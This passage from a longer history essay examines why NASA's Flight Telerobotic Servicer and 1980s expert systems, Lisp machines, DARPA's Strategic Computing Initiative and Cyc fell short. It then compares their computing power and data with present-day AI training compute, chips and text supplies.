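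The overall figure measures "earned value", the planned cost of the finished work as a share of the planned cost of all the work. It is more informative than a count of months or money spent, but it does not show how difficult the remaining work would be. The team still had to write most of the code, assemble the parts and test the complete robot, and engineers often discover at this stage that parts do not work together. However, the schedule included 80 spare working days before the hardware was due in June 1993.

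By then the government had spent more than $200 million on the FTS. If all of that had gone into DTF-1, finishing it at the same cost per percentage point would have taken roughly another $80 million. Some of the money had paid for early studies and for the station robot, so the real figure could have been lower. It could also have been higher if testing had gone badly, but $10 million was unlikely to be enough in either case.

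### Technical and institutional causes

NASA said it terminated the programme because of the budget and the lack of a clearly defined mission or user. The order of events supports this explanation. Congress limited the station's budget, NASA removed the robot from the station, and the House committee then cited that removal as its reason for cutting the money. No failed test or impossible requirement came in between. Many of the details come from NASA staff and advisers who wanted space robotics to continue and had reason to blame budgets before engineering. But the House committee, which was trying to cut the programme, also cited the lost mission.

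Technical problems made the robot easier to drop. It was over budget, its first flight was more than a year late, and its control system had missed its timing target. If a cheaper robot had flown successfully in 1991, NASA would have had better evidence to offer its critics. Faster computers would have helped with the timing, but NASA would still have had no job for the robot on the new station.

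The robot's lack of autonomy may also have reduced its value. Under the new plan, the station would be occupied only during astronauts' visits for about three years. The FTS needed an operator nearby, so it could not have made repairs while the station was empty. But its lack of autonomy cannot explain why NASA cancelled it and kept Canada's manipulator, which was also to begin with a human operator and gain autonomy later.

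Money and diplomacy explain that choice better. Canada was paying for its own machine, so removing it would have saved NASA little and upset a partner that had joined the station by formal agreement. Removing the FTS saved American money at once. In 1986 the House subcommittee had feared that NASA would give up an American robot to secure foreign participation, and five years later limits that Congress had imposed helped to produce that result.

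The project also needed someone to pay its large initial costs, but after the station programme gave up the robot, nobody with enough money needed it. NASA estimated that once development was finished, further one-armed systems would cost only $10 million to $15 million each. If ten missions had shared $200 million of development, each would have paid $20 million plus the price of its own robot. But the first mission would have had to pay for all the development unless others promised to join, so every possible customer had a reason to wait. Many saw the value of repairing equipment in orbit but lacked the money. NASA's technology office could not take on the cost and risk of a major flight project either.

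### What NASA learned and kept

The main lesson NASA's engineers drew was, again, to start with the tasks by studying the worksite and the sequence of movements before using simulations to choose the arms, cameras and controls.

The requirement for movements of 0.001 inch shows how one specification can raise costs throughout a design. It called for very precise joint sensors and contributed to the decision to put the control electronics inside the arm, close to those sensors. The arm's sections then had to be large enough to shed the electronics' heat without fans or pumps. If an analysis of the tasks had shown that larger steps were good enough, the designers could have used simpler parts throughout.

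The engineers also recommended setting upper limits on performance as well as minimums. The arm needs enough force to turn a bolt, but not so much that it damages the bolt, the tool or itself. They advised setting safety rules before designing hardware, making every requirement measurable and involving astronauts from the start. These recommendations were sensible, but they probably would not have saved the FTS, because even a carefully specified robot would have lost its main job when the frame no longer needed assembly in orbit.

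Parts that worked well in a laboratory also added to the cost. Many of the electronic components had never flown in space, and analysis and testing showed that they would not reliably survive launch vibration, temperature changes and vacuum. The team checked every electronic part for loose particles and took apart a sample from each batch of certain circuits. These checks were expensive, but they found defects that could have ended the mission. NASA's engineers complained that robotics researchers had not anticipated such problems, partly because broken components are easy to replace in a laboratory.

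After the termination, two NASA centres divided the remaining work. Langley Research Center was to receive a hydraulic arm with the same joints and software as the flight arm, for testing new methods on the ground. Johnson Space Center was to receive the flight arm. Chladek and Craver (1994) reported in *Space flight manipulator technologies and requirements for the NASA Flight Telerobotic Servicer* that the team completed and tested one arm suitable for flight qualification. They also described an experiment in which operators on the ground would control this arm while it was attached to the end of the shuttle's arm.

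Some of the technology reached industry, which had been the main purpose of Congress's order. According to NASA, the company that made the force sensor began applying what it had learned to its commercial products, and the firm that made the compact circuit boards used the same technique in electronic card locks for hotels. The Canadian company building the station's manipulator ordered a prototype part of the FTS computer, and Japan formally asked for the flight computer and software for its own experiment. Most of this was early interest, and there are no sales figures to show how much American industry gained. Many of the suppliers were small firms that had counted on the FTS for further work, and NASA doubted they would survive. The people who best understood the design were already moving to other projects.

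## Expert systems, Lisp machines and US military AI in practice

Unlike ICOT's applications, some AI programs of the 1980s had a customer with a job for them to do. The best known was R1, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to prepare orders for assembly. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on it in December 1978. DEC later renamed it XCON.

### R1/XCON

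DEC let its customers choose their own components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. McDermott (1981), in *The Formative Years*, describes the work this created. A typical order for a VAX-11/780 computer had about 90 components, chosen from some 420. Employees called technical editors had to spot missing parts and draw a plan showing where everything went. DEC had tried several times to automate this work with ordinary programs and failed.

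R1 used forward chaining. It kept descriptions of the ordered parts in a working memory, looked for rules whose conditions matched them, applied one, and repeated the process. An order took about 1,000 such steps, with an average of three possible paths at each step. Exploring all those paths would have been infeasible, but the rules were detailed enough to pick a correct step almost every time, so R1 did very little searching. This strongly supported Feigenbaum's view that knowledge could substitute for computing power, at least in a field where the manufacturer had designed all the parts and knew how they fitted together.

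The number of rules grew quickly. The figures up to 1980 are McDermott's. The later ones come from *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a DEC employee, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987).

| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases added |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten to remove duplication |
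| December 1980 | 850 | Floor plans and customers' special requirements added |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Seven years of growth |

R1's first 250 rules took three person-months and could already handle simple orders correctly. McDermott guessed that R1 had half the knowledge it needed, but special situations required twice as many rules as the basic task.

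In late 1979 six specialists checked R1's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that human editors did not work out. DEC put the program into regular use, but between May and December 1980 factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the data entered, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Only the first three were faults in R1's knowledge, so its failure rate was roughly 24 per cent of orders. DEC had expected less than 10 per cent. McDermott explained that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, and a test on 50 of them could not show how it would perform on the rest.

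R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main reasons for building it, but this feature drew a complaint unrelated to accuracy. About a fifth of the orders a factory received were incomplete, and the factory assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest. It could not use a plan that included parts nobody had ordered. McDermott and his colleagues changed the program to configure these orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without.

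According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, XCON eventually configured almost every DEC computer and saved the company $25 million a year. The article does not show how the saving was calculated or whether DEC had subtracted the cost of upkeep. In 1980 DEC planned a group of 12 people for R1. Even 100 people at $100,000 each would have cost $10 million a year, so the program probably paid for itself if the claimed saving is even roughly correct.

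### The cost of another rule

Upkeep was the harder problem. Consider a simplified configuration program, with cabinets that have four slots each, and two rules:

1. If a disk drive has no place and a cabinet has a free slot, put the drive there.
2. If a cabinet holds three drives and has a free slot, put a fan there.

Each rule is sensible by itself, but they conflict when a customer orders four drives. Once three are in the cabinet, both rules apply to the last slot. If the first rule runs, the cabinet has no fan and may overheat, and if the second runs, the fourth drive has nowhere to go. The programmer therefore writes a third rule that adds another cabinet when three drives are in place and a fourth is waiting. But this rule applies in the same situation as the other two, so the programmer has to make sure it runs before them and then check how it affects the rules about cables and floor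 space.

With n rules there are n(n−1)/2 pairs that might interfere in this way:

| Rules | Possible pairs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 250 | 31,125 |
| 750 | 280,875 |
| 6,200 | 19,216,900 |

Between the prototype and 1987, the number of rules in R1 increased 25-fold and the number of possible pairs of rules more than 600-fold. McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, so most pairs never interact. If 6,200 rules fall into 62 separate groups of 100, only about 307,000 pairs can interact. This reduction depends on the subtasks staying separate. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development*, a technical report from the University of Maryland, lists the resulting faults as common to large rule-based programs: rules that run when they should not or in the wrong order, and changes that are difficult to make.

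DEC also kept changing its products. Soloway and colleagues report that about half of XCON's rules changed every year, or about 12 every working day. Wright (1993) puts the yearly figure for product knowledge at 40 to 50 per cent. XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987, but it was becoming harder to modify, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language called RIME. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system. DEC's engineers had needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon to take over R1, and the company later set up a 14-week training course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

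A faster computer would not have reduced this work. R1 did run too slowly in 1980, when an average order took about 15 minutes of processor time on a VAX and DEC wanted less than two. But rewriting the software that ran the rules was expected to cut the time to 1.5 minutes on the same machine.

### How many systems lasted

DEC could afford a permanent staff for XCON, but many other owners could not or did not see the need. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) traced by telephone a large group of commercial systems from a catalogue compiled in 1987. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, and most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. Gill found that the main reasons were that users did not accept the systems, developers left, nobody managed the change from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities shifted. Failure to meet technical or economic goals did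 not explain the short lives of many of these systems.

*Death of an expert system* (Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok, 2002) describes how Mary Kay Cosmetics stopped using a program of just over 40 rules for choosing packaging that would not react with a cosmetic. Graduate students built the production version with an $11,000 grant. The program cut about four weeks from each packaging decision, and none of the products developed with it had a reported packaging flaw. After the director who had championed it left, the packaging team needed new rules, but nobody at the company knew how to add them, so the team went back to choosing packaging in meetings.

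Vedder and colleagues blame management, as Gill does, and a trained employee would have saved the system. But the design also had a technical weakness, because the program could acquire new knowledge only through a trained employee. Any company that lost its specialist would have had the same trouble.

Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, followed eight systems that their group at Nokia had begun between 1986 and 1990. Five were still in use in some form, or probably so, more than a decade later. The eight were the group's most influential and widely used systems, so this proportion is weak evidence about expert systems in general. One program for designing radio circuits contained rules collected from experienced engineers. A prototype was fairly easy to build, but keeping the rules up to date became a problem, and only the graphical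 interface survived. Nokia's project planner had a similar history. It could schedule tasks automatically, but users mostly preferred to move them by hand. A program for configuring telephone exchanges was used for years and was dropped only when that business declined.

Published accounts are much more favourable. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, many of which had reportedly cut tasks from days to hours or minutes. But companies have much more reason to announce a new system that saves money than to announce three years later that they have switched it off. Firms may also have hidden their most valuable systems from competitors. The 440 records show that useful expert systems existed in many lines of business, but not what share of all attempts succeeded or how much money companies saved overall. Gill's follow-up is better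 evidence on survival, though it too began with systems that someone had thought worth listing. No comparable count exists for projects that were never catalogued. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (1987), Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal still called their rule-based program one of very few such systems ever to have entered operation.

Defenders of expert systems argue, with a good deal of truth, that the technology became ordinary and lost its name. Software Memories' *AI memories*, one observer's recollections of the industry, equates the old "expert system shell" with what programmers now call a rules engine, a component that applies a company's rules to its data. One of the Nokia programs became a commercial design tool called Design++. But according to *AI memories*, only a few expert systems ever had thousands of rules. The technology survived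 as a convenient way to write down a limited set of policies, a much smaller achievement than the general expertise investors had been promised. Gill notes that a market once forecast at $4 billion turned out to be about a tenth of that size.

### Lisp machines

Companies that sold hardware for AI did worse than companies that used it. Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language designed for manipulating symbols and lists. As it runs, a Lisp program often has to check whether it is handling a number, a list or some other kind of data. Ordinary processors of the early 1980s needed extra instructions for these checks. Symbolics and its competitors sold workstations, called Lisp machines, with processors that did the checks in hardware.

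The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. Yet around 1990 *Expert Systems Strategies*, a trade newsletter, reported that companies using expert systems had grown steadily more confident over the previous three years, helped by new products that ran on mainframes. Customers had stopped wanting a special computer for expert systems, so the collapse is poor evidence that they had given up on the systems themselves.

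Ordinary processors were catching up with Lisp machines, as they later did with ICOT's inference machines. Programmers could also avoid Lisp once they knew what a program had to do. Replacing Lisp with BLISS, a language closer to the hardware, was expected to bring R1 a tenfold gain. Nokia's radio-circuit program never reached many users, partly because it ran in Lisp on an expensive engineering workstation. That program and two others moved to C or C++ and eventually ran on Microsoft Windows.

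### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The Pentagon tried to remove several of these limits at once through the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA (formerly ARPA) began in 1983. DARPA used Japan's Fifth Generation project to persuade Congress to fund the initiative, and Garvey puts the initiative's cost at a billion dollars over a decade. The programme was meant to develop faster chips, parallel computers and AI software together, and combine them in three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders plan battles.

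The applications were meant partly to win funding from Congress. According to a history by the Good Science Project, Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to advance the technology broadly and thought it foolish to promise particular machines by particular dates. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed Congress would not fund anything vaguer. Cooper won, so work on the applications began before the technology they depended on was ready.

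The Pilot's Associate was to be a "virtual crew member" made of five cooperating expert systems, which would plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess the situation, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. DARPA gave Lockheed $13.2 million and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million for two versions, and the companies agreed to pay half the development costs. In March 1988 Lockheed's version ran in a simulated cockpit. It detected and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when circumstances changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. But it ran six times too slowly, taking 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight.

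DARPA had anticipated this and expected faster computers to solve the problem by about 1990. That was reasonable, because a sixfold gain would take about four years if processors quadrupled in speed every three years, as ICOT's did. A second demonstration in November 1989 added reasoning from less reliable sensor data, and the Air Force moved the project towards use in real aircraft. It never reached that stage, and by about 1991 it was clear that the project was ending. The demonstrations are decent evidence that expert systems could handle a set of anticipated emergencies, but they don't show how the program would have behaved in combat, where an enemy tries to create situations nobody has anticipated.

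The Autonomous Land Vehicle had a harder task because it had to see. DARPA's plans included sending an unmanned vehicle on reconnaissance across a minefield. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002), describes the vehicles that the programme funded as slow, expensive and easily confused by small differences in roads or scenery. Their computers could not process even low-resolution colour pictures fast enough to drive by them, and software changes regularly made performance worse. More computing power would clearly have helped, as Moravec had argued in 1976. The goal proved achievable, but decades later than planned. The review traces a line from these vehicles to the DARPA Grand Challenge, a series of races for driverless vehicles in the 2000s, and then to Waymo, whose driverless cars now carry paying passengers.

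Expert systems were supposed to support all three applications. Existing ones had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA promised 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second, or 15 times as many rules running at least 120 times as fast. DARPA got the hardware for this but not the 30,000 rules. According to Roland and Shiman, MYCIN's 475 rules took 20 person-years. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. R1's first 750 rules took less than one person-year, but its builders had manuals and a well-defined task.

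DARPA had hired two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to build a general-purpose expert system that any application could use. By 1987 Jacob Schwartz, who then ran the computing office, was about to end both contracts. Application teams wrote their own specialised software instead. Roland and Shiman concluded that the task was "impossible at current levels of experience and understanding", so the companies were not solely to blame. In their account, the programme's strategy depended on connecting its parts, and "the connection failed", leaving good chips and parallel computers with no general machine intelligence to run on them.

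The reviewer blames technical limits more than managers, arguing that AI lacked both the computing power to do anything useful and methods that could have used such power. In the reviewer's account, expert systems became unmanageable as rules multiplied, and they handled sights and sounds badly. This fits the evidence from XCON. Speed may have mattered for reasoning programs, however, since Bobrow and colleagues pointed out in 1986 that programs working from first principles, instead of ready-made rules, were too slow for large real problems. Faster machines might have made such programs practical, but someone would still have had to write down the principles.

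Speech recognition did much better. By 1987 a system from Carnegie Mellon could recognise 1,000 words in real time with over 90 per cent accuracy. The successful approach used hidden Markov models, the statistical method that ICOT later tried on proteins, and counts of which words tend to follow one another. Engineers derived both from recorded speech and text instead of asking linguists for rules. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) reports that, after the funding cuts of the 1980s, the US government steered AI towards benchmarks, in which researchers compete to make the most accurate predictions on a shared set of examples. Benchmarks made progress easier to measure and favoured methods that learned from examples.

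The programme also had one celebrated success, a planning system for military logistics called DART. Roland and Shiman report that it saved the Defense Department more during the 1991 Gulf War than the whole initiative had cost. A DARPA director said it had repaid 30 years of the agency's spending on AI. Both claims need caution, because DARPA had every reason to make the saving look large. When Roland and Shiman asked DARPA staff for one programme document they could take at face value, nobody could name any.

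### Cyc

Cyc, the longest trial of hand-entered knowledge, began in 1984 at MCC, the American research consortium. Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense, which was also why MYCIN failed to account for a patient who was dying. Cyc's staff used a logical language, from which the program could draw conclusions, to enter facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that people stay dead once they have died. Lenat expected that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

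Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of Cyc puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is 15,000 assertions per person-year, several hundred times the rate at which MYCIN's builders produced rules, although a typical assertion is much simpler than a medical rule. Cyc far exceeded the 30,000 rules that DARPA had wanted, and it benefited from four decades of increasingly fast computers. Liu concludes that it still failed, because it never reached the point where it would learn mostly by itself.

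Lenat's team kept adding knowledge to Cyc for decades, so its failure can't be blamed on stopping too soon, as the failures of most 1980s expert systems could be. Someone could still argue that a larger or better-designed effort would have worked. Cyc is a single project with its own language and management, and the $200 million spent on it over 40 years is less than half of what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation in eleven.

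## How much computing power and data have grown

Cyc's staff began entering facts by hand in 1984. Over the next 40 years computing became perhaps 100,000 times cheaper, and people published more text online than any team of knowledge engineers could have written. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the best recent measurements of computing power in *Trends in AI* (2026), a collection of charts it updates regularly. Records from the 1980s are patchier, so comparisons with that decade are often accurate only to within a factor of ten.

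### Price, speed and training compute

AI researchers usually count computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have fractional parts.

In a comparison of published price trends, Epoch AI cites a 2019 estimate by AI Impacts, another research group, that the speed a dollar buys in ordinary processors doubles every 2.32 years. If that rate held from 1985 to 2025, a dollar bought about 150,000 times as much speed in 2025 as in 1985. Over 40 years, small errors in the rate change the result greatly, and a doubling time of 2.8 years would give a factor of only 20,000.

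AI chips have improved faster than this. Epoch AI calculated that the performance a dollar buys rose by 49 per cent a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Most of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 of 2016 but is roughly 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys 37 times as much performance, which is also an average rise of 49 per cent a year. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, and real programs run more slowly.

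The fastest computers have gained even more, because their builders also connected more processors. The table gives theoretical peak speeds, where 10⁸ means a 1 followed by eight zeros:

| Year | Machine | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | Cray-1 and similar supercomputers | About 10⁸ |
| 1993 | Connection Machine CM-5 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 2018 | Summit | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2026 | LineShine | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ |

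Between 1993 and 2026, the peak speed of the top-ranked supercomputer rose about 21 million-fold, doubling every 16 months on average. LineShine, a Chinese machine, reached 80 per cent of its peak speed on the equation-solving test used to rank supercomputers twice a year, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

Training compute has grown fastest of all. In Epoch AI's data, which start in 2010, it grows 4.4-fold a year. No comparable data cover the 1980s, but the speed of the machines limited how much compute a training run could use. A supercomputer doing 10⁸ operations a second for a year would have completed about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations. A language model that Johns Hopkins University published in 2010 took 5.4 × 10¹⁶ operations to train, which would have kept that machine running for 17 years. The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure was for Grok 4, a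 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It took approximately 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about nine billion times as many as the 2010 model. Developers have probably trained larger models since.

The computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four to six. Over six years, fourfold annual growth compounds to about 4,000-fold and sixfold to about 47,000-fold. Epoch AI estimates about 10,000-fold growth for the whole period.

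Most of this growth came from spending. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in the computing power a dollar buys gives 5.2-fold growth, close to the measured growth in training compute. If budgets had stayed the same, training compute would have grown by about half each year.

### Why the units differ

The Fifth Generation project measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS), the Flight Telerobotic Servicer's designers used millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and AI developers now use FLOP per second. No fixed rate converts one unit into another, because each measures a different kind of work.

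ICOT's standard speed test, a program that joins two lists, contains no arithmetic, so a machine can carry out millions of its steps a second while performing no FLOP. Training a neural network, by contrast, involves no logical inferences and consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers.

Instructions differ in how much work they do. One instruction on an ordinary 1980s processor might add two numbers or move one from memory, whereas one on a current AI chip can multiply two small tables of numbers, which takes thousands of floating-point operations.

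FLOP also differ in precision. Scientific computers normally work with 64-bit numbers, whereas AI training mostly needs 16 bits or fewer, and a chip can process shorter numbers faster. The American supercomputer El Capitan is about nine times as fast on a test that allows lower precision as on the standard one. LineShine, which has no special circuits for low-precision work, is only 3.6 times as fast.

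The Japanese planners knew that logic and arithmetic were different kinds of work. JIPDEC (1982) published a diagram of the future computer with one machine for manipulating symbols and another for numerical calculation. MITI also ran a second project, to build a supercomputer that could perform 10 billion FLOP per second. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, complained that much of the press had lumped the two projects together. Present AI runs on fast numerical machines, the type the Fifth Generation planners considered unsuited to intelligent tasks.

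### The planned inference machine and a current chip

The upper target of 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS) equals 10¹¹ to 10¹² instructions a second, using the planning committee's estimate of 100 to 1,000 instructions per inference. Compute! (1983), a home computer magazine, reported that big computers could manage at most 100,000 LIPS. The committee's estimate was reasonable, since 100,000 LIPS at 100 instructions per inference is 10 million instructions a second, about right for a large mainframe of the time.

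Nvidia's H100 is a convenient chip for comparison because analysts use it as a standard unit of AI computing. It is no longer the newest, and by the end of 2025 buyers were spending far more on the GB300 than on the H100. Epoch AI prices the H100 at $26,000 in 2025, and its figures imply that each dollar bought about 6.1 × 10¹¹ "bit-operations" a second (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each). Multiplying by the price and dividing by 16 gives about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second.

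By this estimate, one H100 is 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as the machine Japan hoped to build. The estimate assumes that one instruction is equivalent to one FLOP, that the chip runs at its peak, and that 16-bit precision is enough. An H100 would not necessarily run ICOT's programs thousands of times as fast, because it reaches its peak only when it performs the same operation on thousands of numbers at once, while a logic program keeps branching and looking things up in memory.

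The table compares the same machines on a hypothetical task, carrying out Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The last row is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre, which Epoch AI estimates has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

| Machine | Operations per second | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Planned inference machine, 100 instructions per inference | 10¹¹ | 160 million years |
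| Planned inference machine, 1,000 instructions per inference | 10¹² | 16 million years |
| One H100 | 10¹⁵ | 16,000 years |
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 4 days |

The calculation assumes that every machine runs at its peak speed. If Colossus 2 achieved a third of its peak, it would need 12 days. The inference machine would also have had too little memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, and the Parallel Inference Machine with the most memory had 20 gigabytes.

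If ICOT had received the complete design of a present language model in 1985, nobody could have trained it. On the same assumptions, however, the planned machine could have trained a smaller network, the Johns Hopkins model of 2010, in 15 hours to six days. The real time would have been longer because ICOT did not design its processors for arithmetic. The comparison still suggests that by the early 1990s hardware was not the only reason learned language models were so small.

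### The servicer's computers and a current robot's

The servicer was to have about 40 MIPS (million instructions per second), shared among 20 computers. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in August 2025, has 14 general-purpose processor cores running at up to 2.6 billion cycles a second. If each core completes one instruction per cycle, the total is about 36,000 MIPS, or 900 times the servicer's. The servicer's computers could carry out at most 800,000 instructions in a full 20-millisecond control cycle, including the half reserved for sending data. A single Jetson Thor core would need about 0.3 milliseconds to carry out the same number.

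Computing time would therefore no longer limit how quickly an astronaut felt the arm touch something. Jetson Thor also has a processor for neural networks, which Nvidia rates at about 2,000 trillion operations a second on four-bit numbers. This figure can't be meaningfully compared with the servicer's 40 million because the units differ. More importantly, the servicer had no equivalent processor. Andary and colleagues expected NASA to add computers for vision later, as the robot became more autonomous.

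The comparison also overstates how much computing power a robot in orbit would have. Jetson Thor is made for use on Earth, and computers that can withstand the radiation in space are usually much slower.

### From rules to text

The planners presented the Fifth Generation project at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. According to the minutes in JIPDEC's report, C. Read, who directed a research organisation owned by British banks, told them that work on organising information for expert systems had to start at once. He feared that the technical tools would otherwise have no organised information to work on.

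Very little text was then in a form that computers could read. The Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English from the 1960s that linguists still used in the 1980s, had about a million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. Converting everything into tokens gives a rough comparison with the rule bases:

| Collection | Size | Approximate tokens |
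|---|---|---|
| XCON, 1987 | 6,200 rules | 600,000 |
| Brown Corpus | 1 million words | 1.3 million |
| Cyc, after four decades | 30 million assertions | 600 million |
| Llama 3's training text, 2024 | | 15 trillion |

The conversion assumes 100 tokens for an XCON rule, 20 for a Cyc assertion and four tokens for every three words. The first two are guesses, but even if they are wrong by a factor of ten, Llama 3's training text is still thousands of times as large as Cyc. It doesn't contain thousands of times as much knowledge, because ordinary text is full of repetition, contradiction and error. A program can use a Cyc assertion as written, but a model has to be trained on the same fact in many forms before it can use that fact reliably.

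Text is much cheaper to obtain than hand-written rules, however. A writer producing 1,000 words a day for 250 days a year would need about 45 million years to write 15 trillion tokens, compared with the 2,000 person-years spent on Cyc. No government or company could have commissioned so much writing, but in the 1990s people began putting text on the World Wide Web for their own reasons. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has copied billions of web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Developers pay to collect and filter this material, and sometimes to license more, but they do not have to interview specialists and write down rules.

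The web opened to the public in 1991, when the Fifth Generation project was nearly over. Even with access to web text, the project's computers could not have stored as much as Llama 3 was trained on. At about four bytes per token, that text fills 60,000 gigabytes, or 3,000 times the memory of the best-equipped Parallel Inference Machine.

### When the text runs out

Developers have increased their use of text faster than people write new text. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of high-quality text is about 300 trillion tokens and that developers will use all of it between 2026 and 2032. This stock is 20 times what Meta used for Llama 3. If the largest training sets doubled every year from 2024, they would reach that size around 2028.

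The date when developers could run out of high-quality human writing is uncertain because it depends on what counts as high quality and how fast training sets grow. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, though a model learns less from each repetition. If they ran out, they could no longer improve new models simply by adding more human writing, but existing models would not get worse.

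Developers already have two other sources of training material. One is synthetic data, which is text that a model writes to train itself or another model. A developer might have a model rewrite a badly explained proof in several clearer ways and discard the versions that contain mistakes, because a model trained on them would learn those mistakes.

The other source is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a score, and its parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The quasigroup problems that ICOT studied with its theorem prover would be a suitable task. The model would try many ways of filling in a table, a short program would check each result against the rules, and the model would learn from the successful attempts without anyone having written down a solution beforehand.

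This approach replaces scarce text with computing power, but it works best where answers are easy to check. A computer can test a program or check a formal proof in seconds, but it can't as easily check whether a legal argument is sound or whether a patient received the right treatment. For those questions, a developer must rely on human judgement or on another model's evaluation. The old difficulty of obtaining specialists' knowledge therefore remains in these fields, although specialists now judge answers instead of dictating rules.

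### Inputs and ability

Growth in computing power and data does not by itself prove that AI systems have become more capable. The Strategic Computing Initiative and Cyc both benefited from much faster hardware and still missed their main goals.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of what models can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. Among models without this feature, the rate is 6 points. Training compute was already growing about fivefold a year before reasoning models appeared, so its growth alone poorly explains the difference. A change of method, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning, probably contributed a good deal.

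### Limits on further growth

The need for electricity makes expanding AI data centres slow and expensive, but it has not stopped expansion yet. The largest now need almost a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes and more than 20 times what LineShine uses. Epoch AI finds that builders can complete a site of that size in about two years. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have computing capacity equal to 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of Colossus 2.

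The supply of chips may be a tighter limit. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, their share of the supply will double each year. Starting from 5 per cent, they would need all of it in a little over four years. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to grow faster than the industry because most AI computing power still belongs to other users. Once the leading developers hold a much larger share, they can grow only as fast as production does. Companies already invest nearly $1 trillion a year in AI, so speeding up production further would require dramatic changes in the economy.

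Memory chips and other components are also scarce. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes the shortage to purchases by large cloud companies, five of which owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This has affected other buyers, with only 27 new machines entering the November 2026 ranking of the 500 fastest supercomputers, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993. The combined speed of all 500 rose by 4.4 per cent in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

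Developers have also gained computing power by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of the leading training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic. A developer who starts a very long run may finish behind a competitor who started later with better chips and methods, much as ICOT's special processors fell behind ordinary ones. On current trends, the leading runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaced this source of growth, the fivefold yearly increase in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but they would again face the problem of chip supply.

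This growth depends on investors continuing to pay for it. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would rise about 3,000-fold in five years. If budgets stopped rising and the only gains came from cheaper chips, it would rise about sevenfold. In the 1980s, businesses and other customers paid for faster processors that AI researchers could also use, so hardware kept improving through the AI winter. A similar loss of confidence now would probably slow the growth of training compute much more.

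## Experiments that separate computing power, data and method

Computing power, data and methods all improved between the 1980s and the 2020s, so the historical record alone can't show how much each contributed. Experiments come closer, because a researcher can run an old program on a new computer, or a new program on an old one, and see what changes.

### A 1989 network on a 2022 laptop

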